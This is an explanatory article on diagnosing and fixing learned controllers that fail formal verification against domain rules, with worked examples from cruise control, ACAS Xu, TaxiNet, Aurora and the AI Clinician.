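# What to do when a formal check finds that a learned controller breaks a domain rule

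## What it means for a learned controller to fail a check against domain knowledge

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes, how far a ventilation damper opens, or what dose a drug-dosing adviser recommends. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as equations or tables. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that engineers train. They give the network recorded decisions to imitate, or they let it try actions in a simulator and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Training by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning, and the finished controller is called a policy, which is a mapping from the current state to an action.

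Training improves a controller's results on the states that occur in training, but it does not guarantee that the controller will respect a hard limit in other states. People who work in a field usually know some hard limits already, from physics, law or long practice, and can write them down as domain rules. Formal verification checks mathematically whether such a rule holds for every state in a stated set, including states that nobody tested. When the check finds a state in which the controller breaks the rule, the designers have to decide what to change.

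Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds the speed the driver has chosen and slows the car behind slower traffic. Suppose the car is closing on a vehicle that keeps a steady speed. Let p be the gap in metres, v the closing speed in m/s and b the deceleration under full braking, here 5 m/s². Full braking removes the closing speed in v/b seconds. The closing speed averages v/2 over that time, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2b) metres. The car can therefore avoid a collision only if p ≥ v²/(2b).

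At v = 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop under full braking. Suppose the gap is 41 m, so full braking would leave 1 m to spare. The learned controller instead brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second, until its next decision. The gap shrinks by 9.75 m, leaving v = 19 and p = 31.25, but stopping from 19 m/s takes 36.1 m. A crash is now unavoidable, although the cars are still more than 31 m apart. Even with full braking from then on, they collide at about 7 m/s. The same calculation for other brake settings shows that braking at less than roughly 4.5 m/s² in that first half second makes a crash unavoidable.

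### From expert knowledge to a specification

A verifier needs a rule such as "don't hit the car in front" written as a formula. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which engineers model the system as a set of states with possible moves between them, then write the requirement as a property of whole sequences of states. Linear Temporal Logic, a standard language for such properties, adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". Signal Temporal Logic adds numerical thresholds and time windows, and also measures how far a run satisfies or misses the requirement. In either language, the cruise-control rule is "always p ≥ 0".

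A domain rule can require a behavior as well as forbid one. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) studies Aurora, a learned program that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. When Aurora's inputs show excellent network conditions, it should never lower the rate. This is a safety property, meaning that a bad state never occurs. If those conditions persist, Aurora should eventually raise the rate. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens.

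Experts supply assumptions as well as rules. The cruise-control calculation relied on a road that allows 5 m/s² of braking, a lead vehicle that doesn't slow down, a sensor that measures the gap correctly and a new decision every half second. The domain rules and assumptions make up the knowledge base, and the specification is the knowledge base written in a formal language. A proof's guarantee holds only when the assumptions are true.

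A published test case shows how narrow those assumptions can be. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition among verification tools. One of its benchmarks is a small cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons. The rule is stricter than avoiding contact, since the gap must stay at or above 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the car's own speed, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. The lead car starts between 79 and 100 m ahead, both cars start within narrow speed ranges, and the lead car then brakes on a command of −2 m/s². The rule has to hold for five seconds. A proof for this benchmark does not cover a lead car that brakes at 6 m/s².

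### What a verifier returns

Amir and colleagues describe the usual way to check a neural network. The engineer states a pre-condition on the input, which describes the situations of interest, and a post-condition on the output, which describes the *opposite* of the wanted behaviour. The verifier then searches for an input for which both hold. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every situation the pre-condition covers. In the cruise-control case, the pre-condition might be v = 20 and p = 41, and the post-condition "braking below 4.5 m/s²". The controller brakes at 2 m/s² in that state, which satisfies the post-condition, so the state is a counterexample.

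Often the verifier returns neither a proof nor a counterexample, because it ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse. This result, "unknown", is not evidence for or against the controller. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the main competition for network verifiers, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network on that input. Anyone can check a counterexample this way, but there is no such quick test for a proof, which covers infinitely many inputs.

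Some tools only search for counterexamples, which is called falsification. Falsification is good at finding faults, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that none exists.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still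 go wrong between the tested points.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier, Reluplex, to close those gaps. The networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged (on) or turn a negative one into zero (off). Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations that the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, can solve. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It lets its trial solution temporarily violate the ReLU relations, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into on and off cases only for a ReLU that keeps needing repair. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

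The Reluplex paper checked ten properties that experts would expect to hold, some on a single network and some on dozens. Six held on every network tested. Another held on 41 networks, but the check timed out on the other four. The check of an eighth property also timed out. Reluplex found counterexamples to the remaining two, and what happened next was very different in each case.

One property required that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should answer either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After about eleven hours of computing, Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. The other property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed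 on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The counterexamples were valid, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the expectation mistaken. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they can still advise a turn for a distant intruder if the last advisory was a turn.

Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that its safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

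### The network alone and the closed loop

All of these ACAS Xu properties concern only whether a network gives the right advisory for a given input. They don't establish that an aircraft following the advisories stays clear of the other one. Establishing that requires checking the closed loop, which consists of the controller and the system it controls, called the plant. In a closed loop, each action changes the next input. Amir and colleagues compare checking several decisions in a row to checking a considerably larger network.

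Most closed-loop tools work with reachable sets. They begin with every allowed starting state, compute all the actions the network could output from those states, and use the plant's equations to compute the set of states the system could be in at the next decision, one control period later. They repeat this up to a time limit. If none of the sets touches the forbidden region, no run breaks the rule within that time.

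Exact reachable sets quickly become too complicated to store, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes. Such an over-approximation contains every state that the system can reach and possibly some that it cannot. Suppose that after a few seconds the car's closing speed lies between 18 and 20 m/s, and the controller keeps a longer gap at a higher speed: 34 m at 18, 42 m at 20, and in a straight line between. Every one of these states is recoverable. A tool that records only the range of each quantity will store a box, and one corner of the box pairs 20 m/s with 34 m, from which a crash is certain. No run ever gets there. So when an over-approximation stays clear of the forbidden region, the rule really does hold, whereas when it touches the region the alarm may be spurious. (How to tell is part of diagnosing a violation.)

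The excess also accumulates, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step left. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, puts the practical limit of such guarantees at seconds, which is too short for a flight of several hours. K-induction can avoid this limit, and Amir and colleagues apply it to Aurora and two other learned systems. The verifier looks for a run of k consecutive steps, starting from any state, that ends in a violation. If there is none, the rule holds at every step. If there is one that doesn't begin in a permitted starting state, the result is inconclusive and the verifier has to try a larger k.

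The mistake can happen earlier in a run than the violation. The losing set is the set of states from which no available action can prevent a later violation. For the cruise control, it is every state with p < v²/(2b). The controller entered this set by braking only gently for a single half second. Even with full braking from then on, the cars would touch 2.4 seconds later. An investigator who looked only at the moment of contact might find the controller acting correctly and miss the earlier mistake.

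This is why a useful rule often targets the step into the losing set rather than the accident itself. In Mitsch's framework, a prediction of this kind gives each action a safety margin, and a negative margin means that the action will inevitably lead to a later violation unless a safe fallback replaces it. If experts can prove that an action that avoids the losing set is always available, and a verifier can show that the network always picks such an action, then no crash will occur, however long the drive lasts. The experts' proof handles the hard reasoning about time, so the verifier only has to check the network.

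The result of a closed-loop check also depends on what the specification assumes about people. One ARCH-COMP26 benchmark uses a system related to ACAS Xu that instructs a pilot to climb or descend. The rule is to stay at least 100 feet above or below the other aircraft. For an aircraft that is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that the system's networks satisfy the rule if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both tools found violations with the same networks when they assumed the worst permitted acceleration instead.

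### How far verification reaches in 2026

Tools that check a network alone can now handle much more than 300 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2025, runs on graphics processors and accepts convolutional networks, which process images, and transformers, the design behind language models. That year's competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as "an open problem".

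Closed-loop tools cope with much less. Four of them took part in ARCH-COMP26, on 12 benchmarks, and some of the results that Sasaki and colleagues report look like this (a dash means no reported result):

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated | proved, 4.1 s |
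| Airplane | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

All the tools handle the cruise-control network easily. The quadrotor row shows how much an "unknown" result depends on the tool. CORA proved the property in half a minute, JuliaReach could not settle it, and CROWN-Reach proved it only after splitting the starting states into 1,024 pieces. The pendulum results seem to contradict each other because immrax analysed a different system from the other tools. It treats the controller as acting continuously, while the others let it act at fixed intervals.

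Spacecraft docking has stayed unsolved for another year, although the spacecraft has only four state variables and the network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The rule is difficult to check because it sets a speed limit that rises with distance, and computing speed and distance from the state variables takes squares and square roots, which are non-linear. Simulated runs look fine, but CORA's reachable set grows very large, and JuliaReach can prove the rule only when the range of starting speeds is half as wide. The way a controller is trained also affects how long the check takes. On a robot-navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller trained on single points and about 2 seconds for one trained on sets of states.

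No network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The verdicts barely changed from 2025 to 2026, and the most notable change was in JuliaReach's speed. Closed-loop proof over a short horizon is realistic today for a small controller that reads a few meaningful measurements. A large network that steers from camera images is far outside what these benchmarks cover.

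### The possible responses

Designers who face a violation can change the controller, override it or revise the knowledge base. To change it, they retrain it with different data, rewards or penalties, or make a local repair, which alters its output only in the region where it breaks the rule. To override it, they leave the network unchanged and add a separate component that replaces its action during operation whenever that action would break the rule; a shield is a component of this kind that engineers compute from the specification. To revise the knowledge base, they weaken the rule or correct an assumption behind it. For the cruise control, designers could train the network to brake earlier, patch its output near the boundary p = v²/(2b), or add a unit that applies the brakes in its place. They could also measure the brakes again. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², stopping from 19 m/s takes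 only 30.1 m, and the state with 31.25 m to go was never in the losing set.

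## Confirming the violation and finding its cause

A reported violation may not be the controller's fault. It may come from the verifier's approximations, the formula may not match what the expert meant, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together, or an assumption about the environment may be false. It makes sense to rule these out before changing the network. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) that retraining changes a controller everywhere and can introduce new failures. Retraining in response to a false alarm or a badly written formula takes that risk with no benefit.

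### Is the counterexample real?

If the verifier checked the network alone, engineers can run the network on the counterexample and see in seconds whether it breaks the rule. A closed-loop violation takes more work to confirm, because the verifier often returns a region of states that overlaps the forbidden region rather than a specific run. Engineers can simulate the controller from a sample of permitted starting states and look for a run that breaks the rule. Finding one confirms the violation, at least in the simulator, but finding none doesn't rule it out.

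If simulation finds no violation, the next step is to tighten the over-approximation and check again. In the earlier cruise-control example, a single box around the reachable states had a corner in the losing set. The tool could instead slice the speed range and draw a separate box around each slice. With four slices, three of the boxes still have a corner in the losing set, but with eight, none does and the alarm disappears. The tool then has to follow eight boxes through every later step instead of one.

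Some alarms remain after as much tightening as is practical. Kresse and colleagues note that for sufficiently general systems, no algorithm can always decide whether a controller is safe. If simulation can't reproduce such an alarm, it stays unresolved, and the cautious course is to treat it as a violation.

Spurious counterexamples also appear when engineers simplify the query. Amir and colleagues built a verifier, whiRL 2.0, that lets the user drop input fields that seem irrelevant to a rule. Dropping them is also an over-approximation, so if the tool finds a spurious counterexample, it goes back to the original query.

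Even a genuine counterexample may describe a situation that never occurs in operation, because a verifier can pick combinations of numbers that no sensor would produce. Aurora, a program that sets how fast a computer sends data, reads statistics on its last ten rate changes. Two consecutive inputs therefore share nine of their ten entries, and whiRL 2.0 enforces this overlap to rule out impossible runs. The permitted starting states also need checking. Amir and colleagues let Aurora start from any state, because such a program should settle on a good rate from wherever it begins. The same choice for a car would produce many irrelevant counterexamples, since a car never starts a drive at full speed 5 m behind a truck.

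### Does the formula match what the expert meant?

Translating the expert's sentence into logic can introduce small errors that change its meaning. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, give the example of a projector blind that must remain closed for the next five minutes. A small language model translated this with the operator "eventually" instead of "always", so a blind that closed for only an instant would pass. In translating a longer requirement, the same model changed 15 minutes to 15 seconds and left out three of the four conditions.

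The opposite mistake creates false violations. Aurora should *eventually* raise its rate if conditions stay excellent. If the rule said "always" instead of "eventually", a single step of waiting would count as a violation.

There is little good evidence that people can check a formula by reading it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people the board of a simple capture-the-flag game and a Signal Temporal Logic formula that limited how the blue team could move. Participants judged whether the formula was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan satisfied the formula. Each person judged 30 cases, and the average score was 45%. Half of the formulas in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could have expected to score 50%.

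Participants gave mostly correct answers about valid formulas but mostly wrong ones about formulas that allowed blue to lose, which are the ones a safety review has to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped once they had found one winning plan. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar were as confident when wrong as when right. Writing the formula out in English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The game was new to everyone, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that the figure applies to people checking real robots.

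*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether making people show their work helps. Its 55 participants each judged ten formulas in a similar game, but with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw example runs that satisfied the formula. They drew three winning runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any run that didn't satisfy the formula.

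| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 min |
| Draw runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 min |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 min |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, so the drawing took a lot of time for no clear gain. In the group without feedback, about a third of the runs did not satisfy the formula. The exercise is also weak because three winning runs prove very little about all the others. One participant found a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and look for a way it could lose while still obeying the formula, since a single losing run proves that the formula is bad.

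Ye and Yin get much better results by asking users an easier question. Their system translates a requirement into a formula, restates the formula in plain language, and asks the user whether the restatement matches what they meant. If not, the user explains what is wrong and the system tries again. On 500 requirements written by experts, this raised the accuracy of the best language models from 89% to 99%. A language model stood in for the user in that test, but experts who audited 634 of the accepted formulas found only five wrong. Real users took part in 280 sessions with seven models. With the four strongest models, they accepted a formula within ten rounds at least 92% of the time.

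This is consistent with the finding that English versions failed to help, because the participants had different tasks. Ye and Yin's users compared one sentence with another, which is enough to catch a wrong operator or a missing time limit, while the capture-the-flag players had to work out everything a formula permits. An expert can approve an accurate restatement of a rule and still overlook a disastrous run that the rule allows.

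For that second kind of error, concrete runs are more useful than formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which the user only labels example runs as acceptable or not. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the method can start from millions of candidates. Examples also help people trained in logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns driving scenarios from an international standard into formulas, presents STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples of what a formula means. Its makers used it to correct their own drafts.

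A verifier's counterexample is a concrete run, so the most direct test is to show it to the expert without the formula and ask whether the behaviour is acceptable. If the expert sees nothing wrong, either the formula or the rule itself is wrong. The ACAS Xu property about distant intruders was an example of a mistaken rule.

### Can any controller satisfy all the rules?

A specification is realizable if at least one controller can satisfy it under the stated assumptions. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set up an example that is small enough to check by hand. Two cars stand on crossing roads, each 1 m from the centre of the intersection. The other car pulls away at a constant 2 m/s². There are two rules for the controlled car:

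- The two cars must never both be inside the 1 m square at the centre.
- The controlled car's acceleration must stay between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s².

After one second, the other car has travelled exactly 1 m and is at the centre. The controlled car has travelled between 0.75 and 1.25 m, so it is within 25 cm of the centre whatever it does, and both cars are in the square. No controller can satisfy both rules, even though each looks reasonable by itself, so retraining won't help.

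Ghosh and colleagues note that the requirements may be too strong, the assumptions about the environment too weak, or both. Here, letting the controlled car wait would solve the problem, and so would an assurance that the other car stops before the intersection. (Their algorithms locate the conflicting parts of a formula automatically.)

To show that a specification is realizable, engineers need only one controller that satisfies it, even a clumsy one. For the cruise control, "brake fully at all times" avoids a collision from every recoverable state. But it would break any rule requiring the car to make progress, so engineers have to test a controller against all the rules at once.

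If the specification lets the car start inside the losing set, say 30 m behind the other car with a closing speed of 20 m/s, no controller can satisfy it from that state. A search can look for such cases by working backwards from the violation and checking at each earlier decision whether a different action would have led to safety. Kresse and colleagues use a search of this kind. If it reaches the start without finding a safe alternative, their tool returns "unknown" rather than "impossible", because the over-approximation may be the reason none was found.

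### Do the assumptions about the environment hold?

Torfah, Junges and colleagues note in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021) that requirements are usually well understood and easy to formalise, but nobody fully knows the environmental conditions under which a learned system works. Their example is a network that reads speed signs. Engineers train it on labelled photographs of signs, but its accuracy on the road may also depend on the weather or the car's speed, and testing it on those photographs doesn't show the effect of either.

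If an assumption about the environment allows too much, the verifier will report violations that depend on events that can't happen, such as a lead car going from 20 m/s to a standstill in half a second. If it allows too little, the verifier may prove that the controller obeys a rule it then breaks on the road. Engineers can check the assumption by listing everything the environment does in the counterexample and comparing each item with physical limits first, then with recorded data. Physical limits deserve more trust because recorded data can miss real conditions, as a log from one mild summer would miss ice.

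Sometimes a proof depends entirely on such a choice. Pensieve is a learned program that picks the resolution of the next piece of video a player downloads. It should lower the resolution when downloads are slow. Amir and colleagues proved that it does by assuming that each piece holds four seconds of video and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. That seems realistic for a poor connection, but someone who runs the service would have to confirm it. The same goes for the assumption about pilots that decided the result of the climb-or-descend benchmark.

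After correcting an assumption, the designers have to run the verifier again, because the old violation may disappear and new ones may appear.

### Why the controller gets it wrong

A counterexample that survives all these checks is a fault in the controller. There are three usual suspects, and each has its own test.

Missing data is the easiest cause to investigate. Engineers can count how many training states lie near the counterexample, add more, and train again. If the violation goes away, the gap in the data was probably responsible.

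To check whether the reward is wrong, compare the total reward of two runs from the same state, one that breaks the rule and one that obeys it. If the run that breaks the rule scores at least as high, more training will only make the controller better at breaking it. Discounting, which shrinks rewards that arrive later, can cause this even when the penalty looks large. In the cruise-control example, the crash comes about six decisions after the gentle braking that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per decision, the penalty counts for little more than half its nominal size when the controller chooses how hard to brake.

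The network may also be too small to represent the right behaviour. To test this, engineers can train it directly on the correct actions for states around the counterexamples and for a sample of ordinary states. If it can't fit both sets but a larger network can, the original network is too small.

### TaxiNet: finding causes by varying the scene

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system for taxiing an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the plane to estimate how far the plane is left or right of the centreline, and a separate controller steers accordingly. Torfah and colleagues give the example rule that the plane should not be more than 2.5 m off the centreline for more than ten time steps. They had no information about which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not look for gaps in the data.

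Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for failures with VerifAI, a toolkit that runs a system through many simulated situations. It varies meaningful features of the scene and not individual pixels, so every counterexample is a situation that a person can recognise. An updated version of their scene description, published by Torfah and colleagues, covers these ranges:

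- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, with rain in a third of the scenes
- the plane's starting position, up to 8 m from the centreline and anywhere along 2,000 m of runway
- the plane's heading, up to 30 degrees to either side

A flight simulator turns each scene into camera images, and VerifAI records whether the plane kept to the rule and by what margin. It can use the margin to concentrate the search on scenes that come close to a violation. Fremont and colleagues found conditions under which the plane strayed far from the centreline and, in some cases, left the runway entirely.

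They then sorted the counterexamples by kind of failure and confirmed the root cause of each kind with specialised tests. Some scene features occur together. Rainy scenes in this description always have certain types of cloud, for example, so a table of failures alone doesn't show whether rain or cloud is responsible. Removing the rain while keeping the cloud the same can separate the two causes.

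Finally, Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on generated images chosen using these results. This eliminated several of the failure cases and improved the system's overall performance, which suggests that missing data had caused those failures. Other failures remained, and because the method searches by simulation, it can't prove that it found them all.

### Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM: what counterexamples can reveal

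Rules are easier to write when the network's inputs are a few meaningful numbers instead of an image. Aurora takes three statistics for each of its last ten rate changes: whether delays are growing, how the current delay compares with the lowest so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate at which data arrives. Amir and colleagues define "excellent conditions" as almost no growth in delay, a delay close to the minimum, and data arriving as fast as it is sent, across all ten entries. The rule restricts the network's output under those conditions, where a positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it.

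They wrote similar rules for Pensieve and for DeepRM, a program that assigns processors and memory to a queue of computing jobs. An earlier version of their tool had already found the violations, and whiRL 2.0 added most of the proofs:

| Controller | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, eventually raise the rate | holds |
| Aurora | If conditions stay poor, eventually lower the rate | holds |
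| Aurora | In excellent conditions, never lower the rate at the next step | broken |
| Pensieve | After fast downloads, raise the resolution before the video ends | broken |
| Pensieve | After slow downloads, lower the resolution before the video ends | holds under the assumptions above |
| DeepRM | With everything free and small jobs queued, don't rank "wait" first | holds |
| DeepRM | With nothing free and small jobs queued, rank "wait" first | broken |
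| DeepRM | With nothing free and large jobs queued, rank "wait" first | broken |

A single defect explains all three DeepRM results, the one success and the two failures. Amir and colleagues dropped the inputs that describe how busy the machines are and proved a more general statement: when all the queued jobs are identical, DeepRM always ranks scheduling job number 2 above waiting. The network therefore breaks the second and third rules every time, not only in the two counterexamples. The first rule holds only because of the same bias, so its proof is no evidence that DeepRM has learned when to wait.

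Amir and colleagues attributed the bias to a poor learned policy and did not trace it further. The reward would be worth checking. If the training simulator treats requesting a job that doesn't fit the same as waiting, training doesn't teach the network to distinguish them. The violation might then be harmless in that simulator but a nuisance in a real cluster.

whiRL 2.0 could also measure how badly Aurora breaks the rule. It repeatedly halves a range of possible outputs until it closely bounds the largest rate cut the network can make in excellent conditions. This helps in choosing a remedy, because a tiny unwanted cut matters much less than a large one.

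Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned about the same average reward, then looked at when each copy failed to slow down on a congested network. Some copies failed only if the highest past ratio of sending to arrival rate was at least twice the lowest. Others failed once the ratios went above some fixed level, even if they were steady. If the training data had covered such networks well, copies that behaved differently on them would have earned different rewards. Missing data is therefore the more likely cause, and a larger neural network would probably not have helped.

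### Does the existing controller break the rule too?

A learned controller usually replaces a person, a hand-written program or a table. Checking that predecessor against the same rule takes little work and can show whether the learned controller is an improvement. Amir and colleagues don't check the programs that Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM would replace, so we can't tell from their results whether the learned versions are better.

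If the existing controller obeys this rule and the others from the same starting states, the specification is realizable there and the fault lies in the learned controller. If both controllers break the rule, the formula may be stricter than practitioners intended, or an assumption may be wrong, and the designers would need to return to the earlier checks. The learned controller may also have copied the fault from recorded decisions. In ACAS Xu, where neural networks replace a lookup table, engineers can check the table's advice for the counterexample. If the table gives the same advice, the network inherited the behaviour. Otherwise, the error arose during training.

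A violation isn't acceptable just because existing practice breaks the same rule, since established practice can be unsafe. Equal violation rates can also hide differences in severity, because one controller may break a limit slightly and the other by a wide margin. Human decisions are harder to compare, because a doctor treating sepsis, for example, may have broken the rule in response to something at the bedside that was never recorded. That reason can't justify the same choice by a program that reads only the record. The comparison is also fair only if both decision-makers face the same states, because a controller that drives closer to other cars will create more dangerous situations for itself.

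### From cause to remedy

| Cause | Evidence for it | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious alarm | A tighter analysis proves the rule | Leave the controller alone and keep the tighter proof |
| State that never occurs in operation | Physical limits or the system's own dynamics exclude it | Restrict the states in the specification and check again |
| Formula differs from the intent | The expert rejects the restatement or accepts the counterexample | Rewrite the formula and check again |
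| Mistaken rule | The formula matches the intent, but the expert accepts the behaviour | Revise or relax the rule |
| Rules that no controller can satisfy together | A calculation or exhaustive search rules out every action | Relax a rule, or narrow the assumptions or starting states if the facts allow it |
| False assumption | Measurements or physical limits contradict it | Correct the assumption and check again |
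| Missing training data | Few training states near the counterexample; adding some removes it | Retrain with added data; local repair if the region is small |
| Wrong reward | Breaking the rule earns at least as much as obeying it | Change the reward or penalty and retrain |
| Too little capacity | The network can't fit the correct actions, but a larger one can | Train a larger network, or add a run-time override |
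| Cause still unknown | The violation is real, but the tests disagree | Run-time override while the investigation continues |

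## Retraining the controller

Engineers retrain a controller by changing the training data, the reward or the loss (the error measure that training reduces), then training the network further or from scratch. The result is still a single network, so nothing extra has to run while the machine operates.

Retraining doesn't guarantee that the new controller obeys the rule. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish methods that encourage a controller to meet a specification from methods that establish that it does, and most retraining methods are of the first kind. How much the designers know about whether the new controller complies depends largely on whether they used a verifier as part of retraining.

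### Putting a penalty in the reward

The simplest change is to subtract points whenever the controller breaks the rule. If r(s, a) is the original reward for taking action a in state s, the penalised reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)

where c(s, a) is 1 if the action breaks the rule in that state and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. Training then proceeds as before with r′ in place of r.

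A penalty of λ points per violation rules out a violation only if λ exceeds what the controller could gain by it, and designers rarely know that amount in advance. Suppose one policy never breaks the rule, while another breaks it twice per run but scores 50 points more before penalties. With λ = 20, the second policy is still 10 points ahead, so training will favour it. Raising λ to 30 puts it 10 points behind.

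A very large penalty can make the controller too cautious. A cruise control penalized heavily for getting too close may learn to drive slowly, far behind the traffic. Some training methods adjust λ automatically, raising it while violations are too frequent, but Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* that these methods give no formal guarantee either.

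The timing of the penalty also matters, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes several decisions after the mistake. If the designers penalize the step into the losing set, the penalty applies at full size to the mistaken decision.

### The AI Clinician: a penalty for dangerous doses

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. It can lower blood pressure dangerously, so doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The AI Clinician, a research program from Imperial College London, recommends doses of both. It learned from the records of intensive-care patients, with a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a negative one if not.

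That reward has no term for dangerous doses. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a safety review found no hard-coded rule to prevent the program from making obviously dangerous decisions. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous scenarios. In the table, blood pressure is mean arterial pressure in mm Hg. Central venous pressure (CVP), also in mm Hg, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

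| Scenario | Patient's state | Unsafe decision | Data points in this state | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/hour of fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
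| D | Blood pressure at least 75, CVP at least 15, over 10 L of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL/hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Clinicians made the "unsafe" decision more than half the time in scenarios A and C, which suggests that many had a reason. Festor and colleagues found that untreated low blood pressure was more common in patients who were less ill, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. There is also no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues compared the original program with clinicians again over a range of thresholds. The program made fewer unsafe decisions in three scenarios, and the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant.

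They then subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a decision in the training data matched one of the scenarios. They found by trial and error that this amount was needed to change the program's behaviour. They retrained the program with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state and recommends the action with the highest estimate. The program never treats anyone during this training, so it can learn about the penalty only from occasions when a doctor made an unsafe decision.

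Festor and colleagues counted unsafe decisions across all 984,269 data points:

| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions | Share of all data points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained program made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but about half of that improvement was there before the retraining. The penalty removed 1,150 of the original program's 20,079 unsafe decisions, or just under 6%. By definition, unsafe decisions are impossible outside the four scenarios, and most data points fall outside them. At the points where an unsafe decision was possible, the retrained program still made one about an eighth of the time.

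This may be partly because the penalty only discourages unsafe doses. Q-learning will still recommend one wherever it estimates from the records that the dose is worth over 30 points more than the alternatives, and the records can be misleading. If doctors leave low blood pressure untreated mainly in patients who are otherwise doing well, those patients will tend to survive, and leaving it untreated will look like good treatment. A larger penalty might remove more violations, but it wouldn't correct the misleading estimate.

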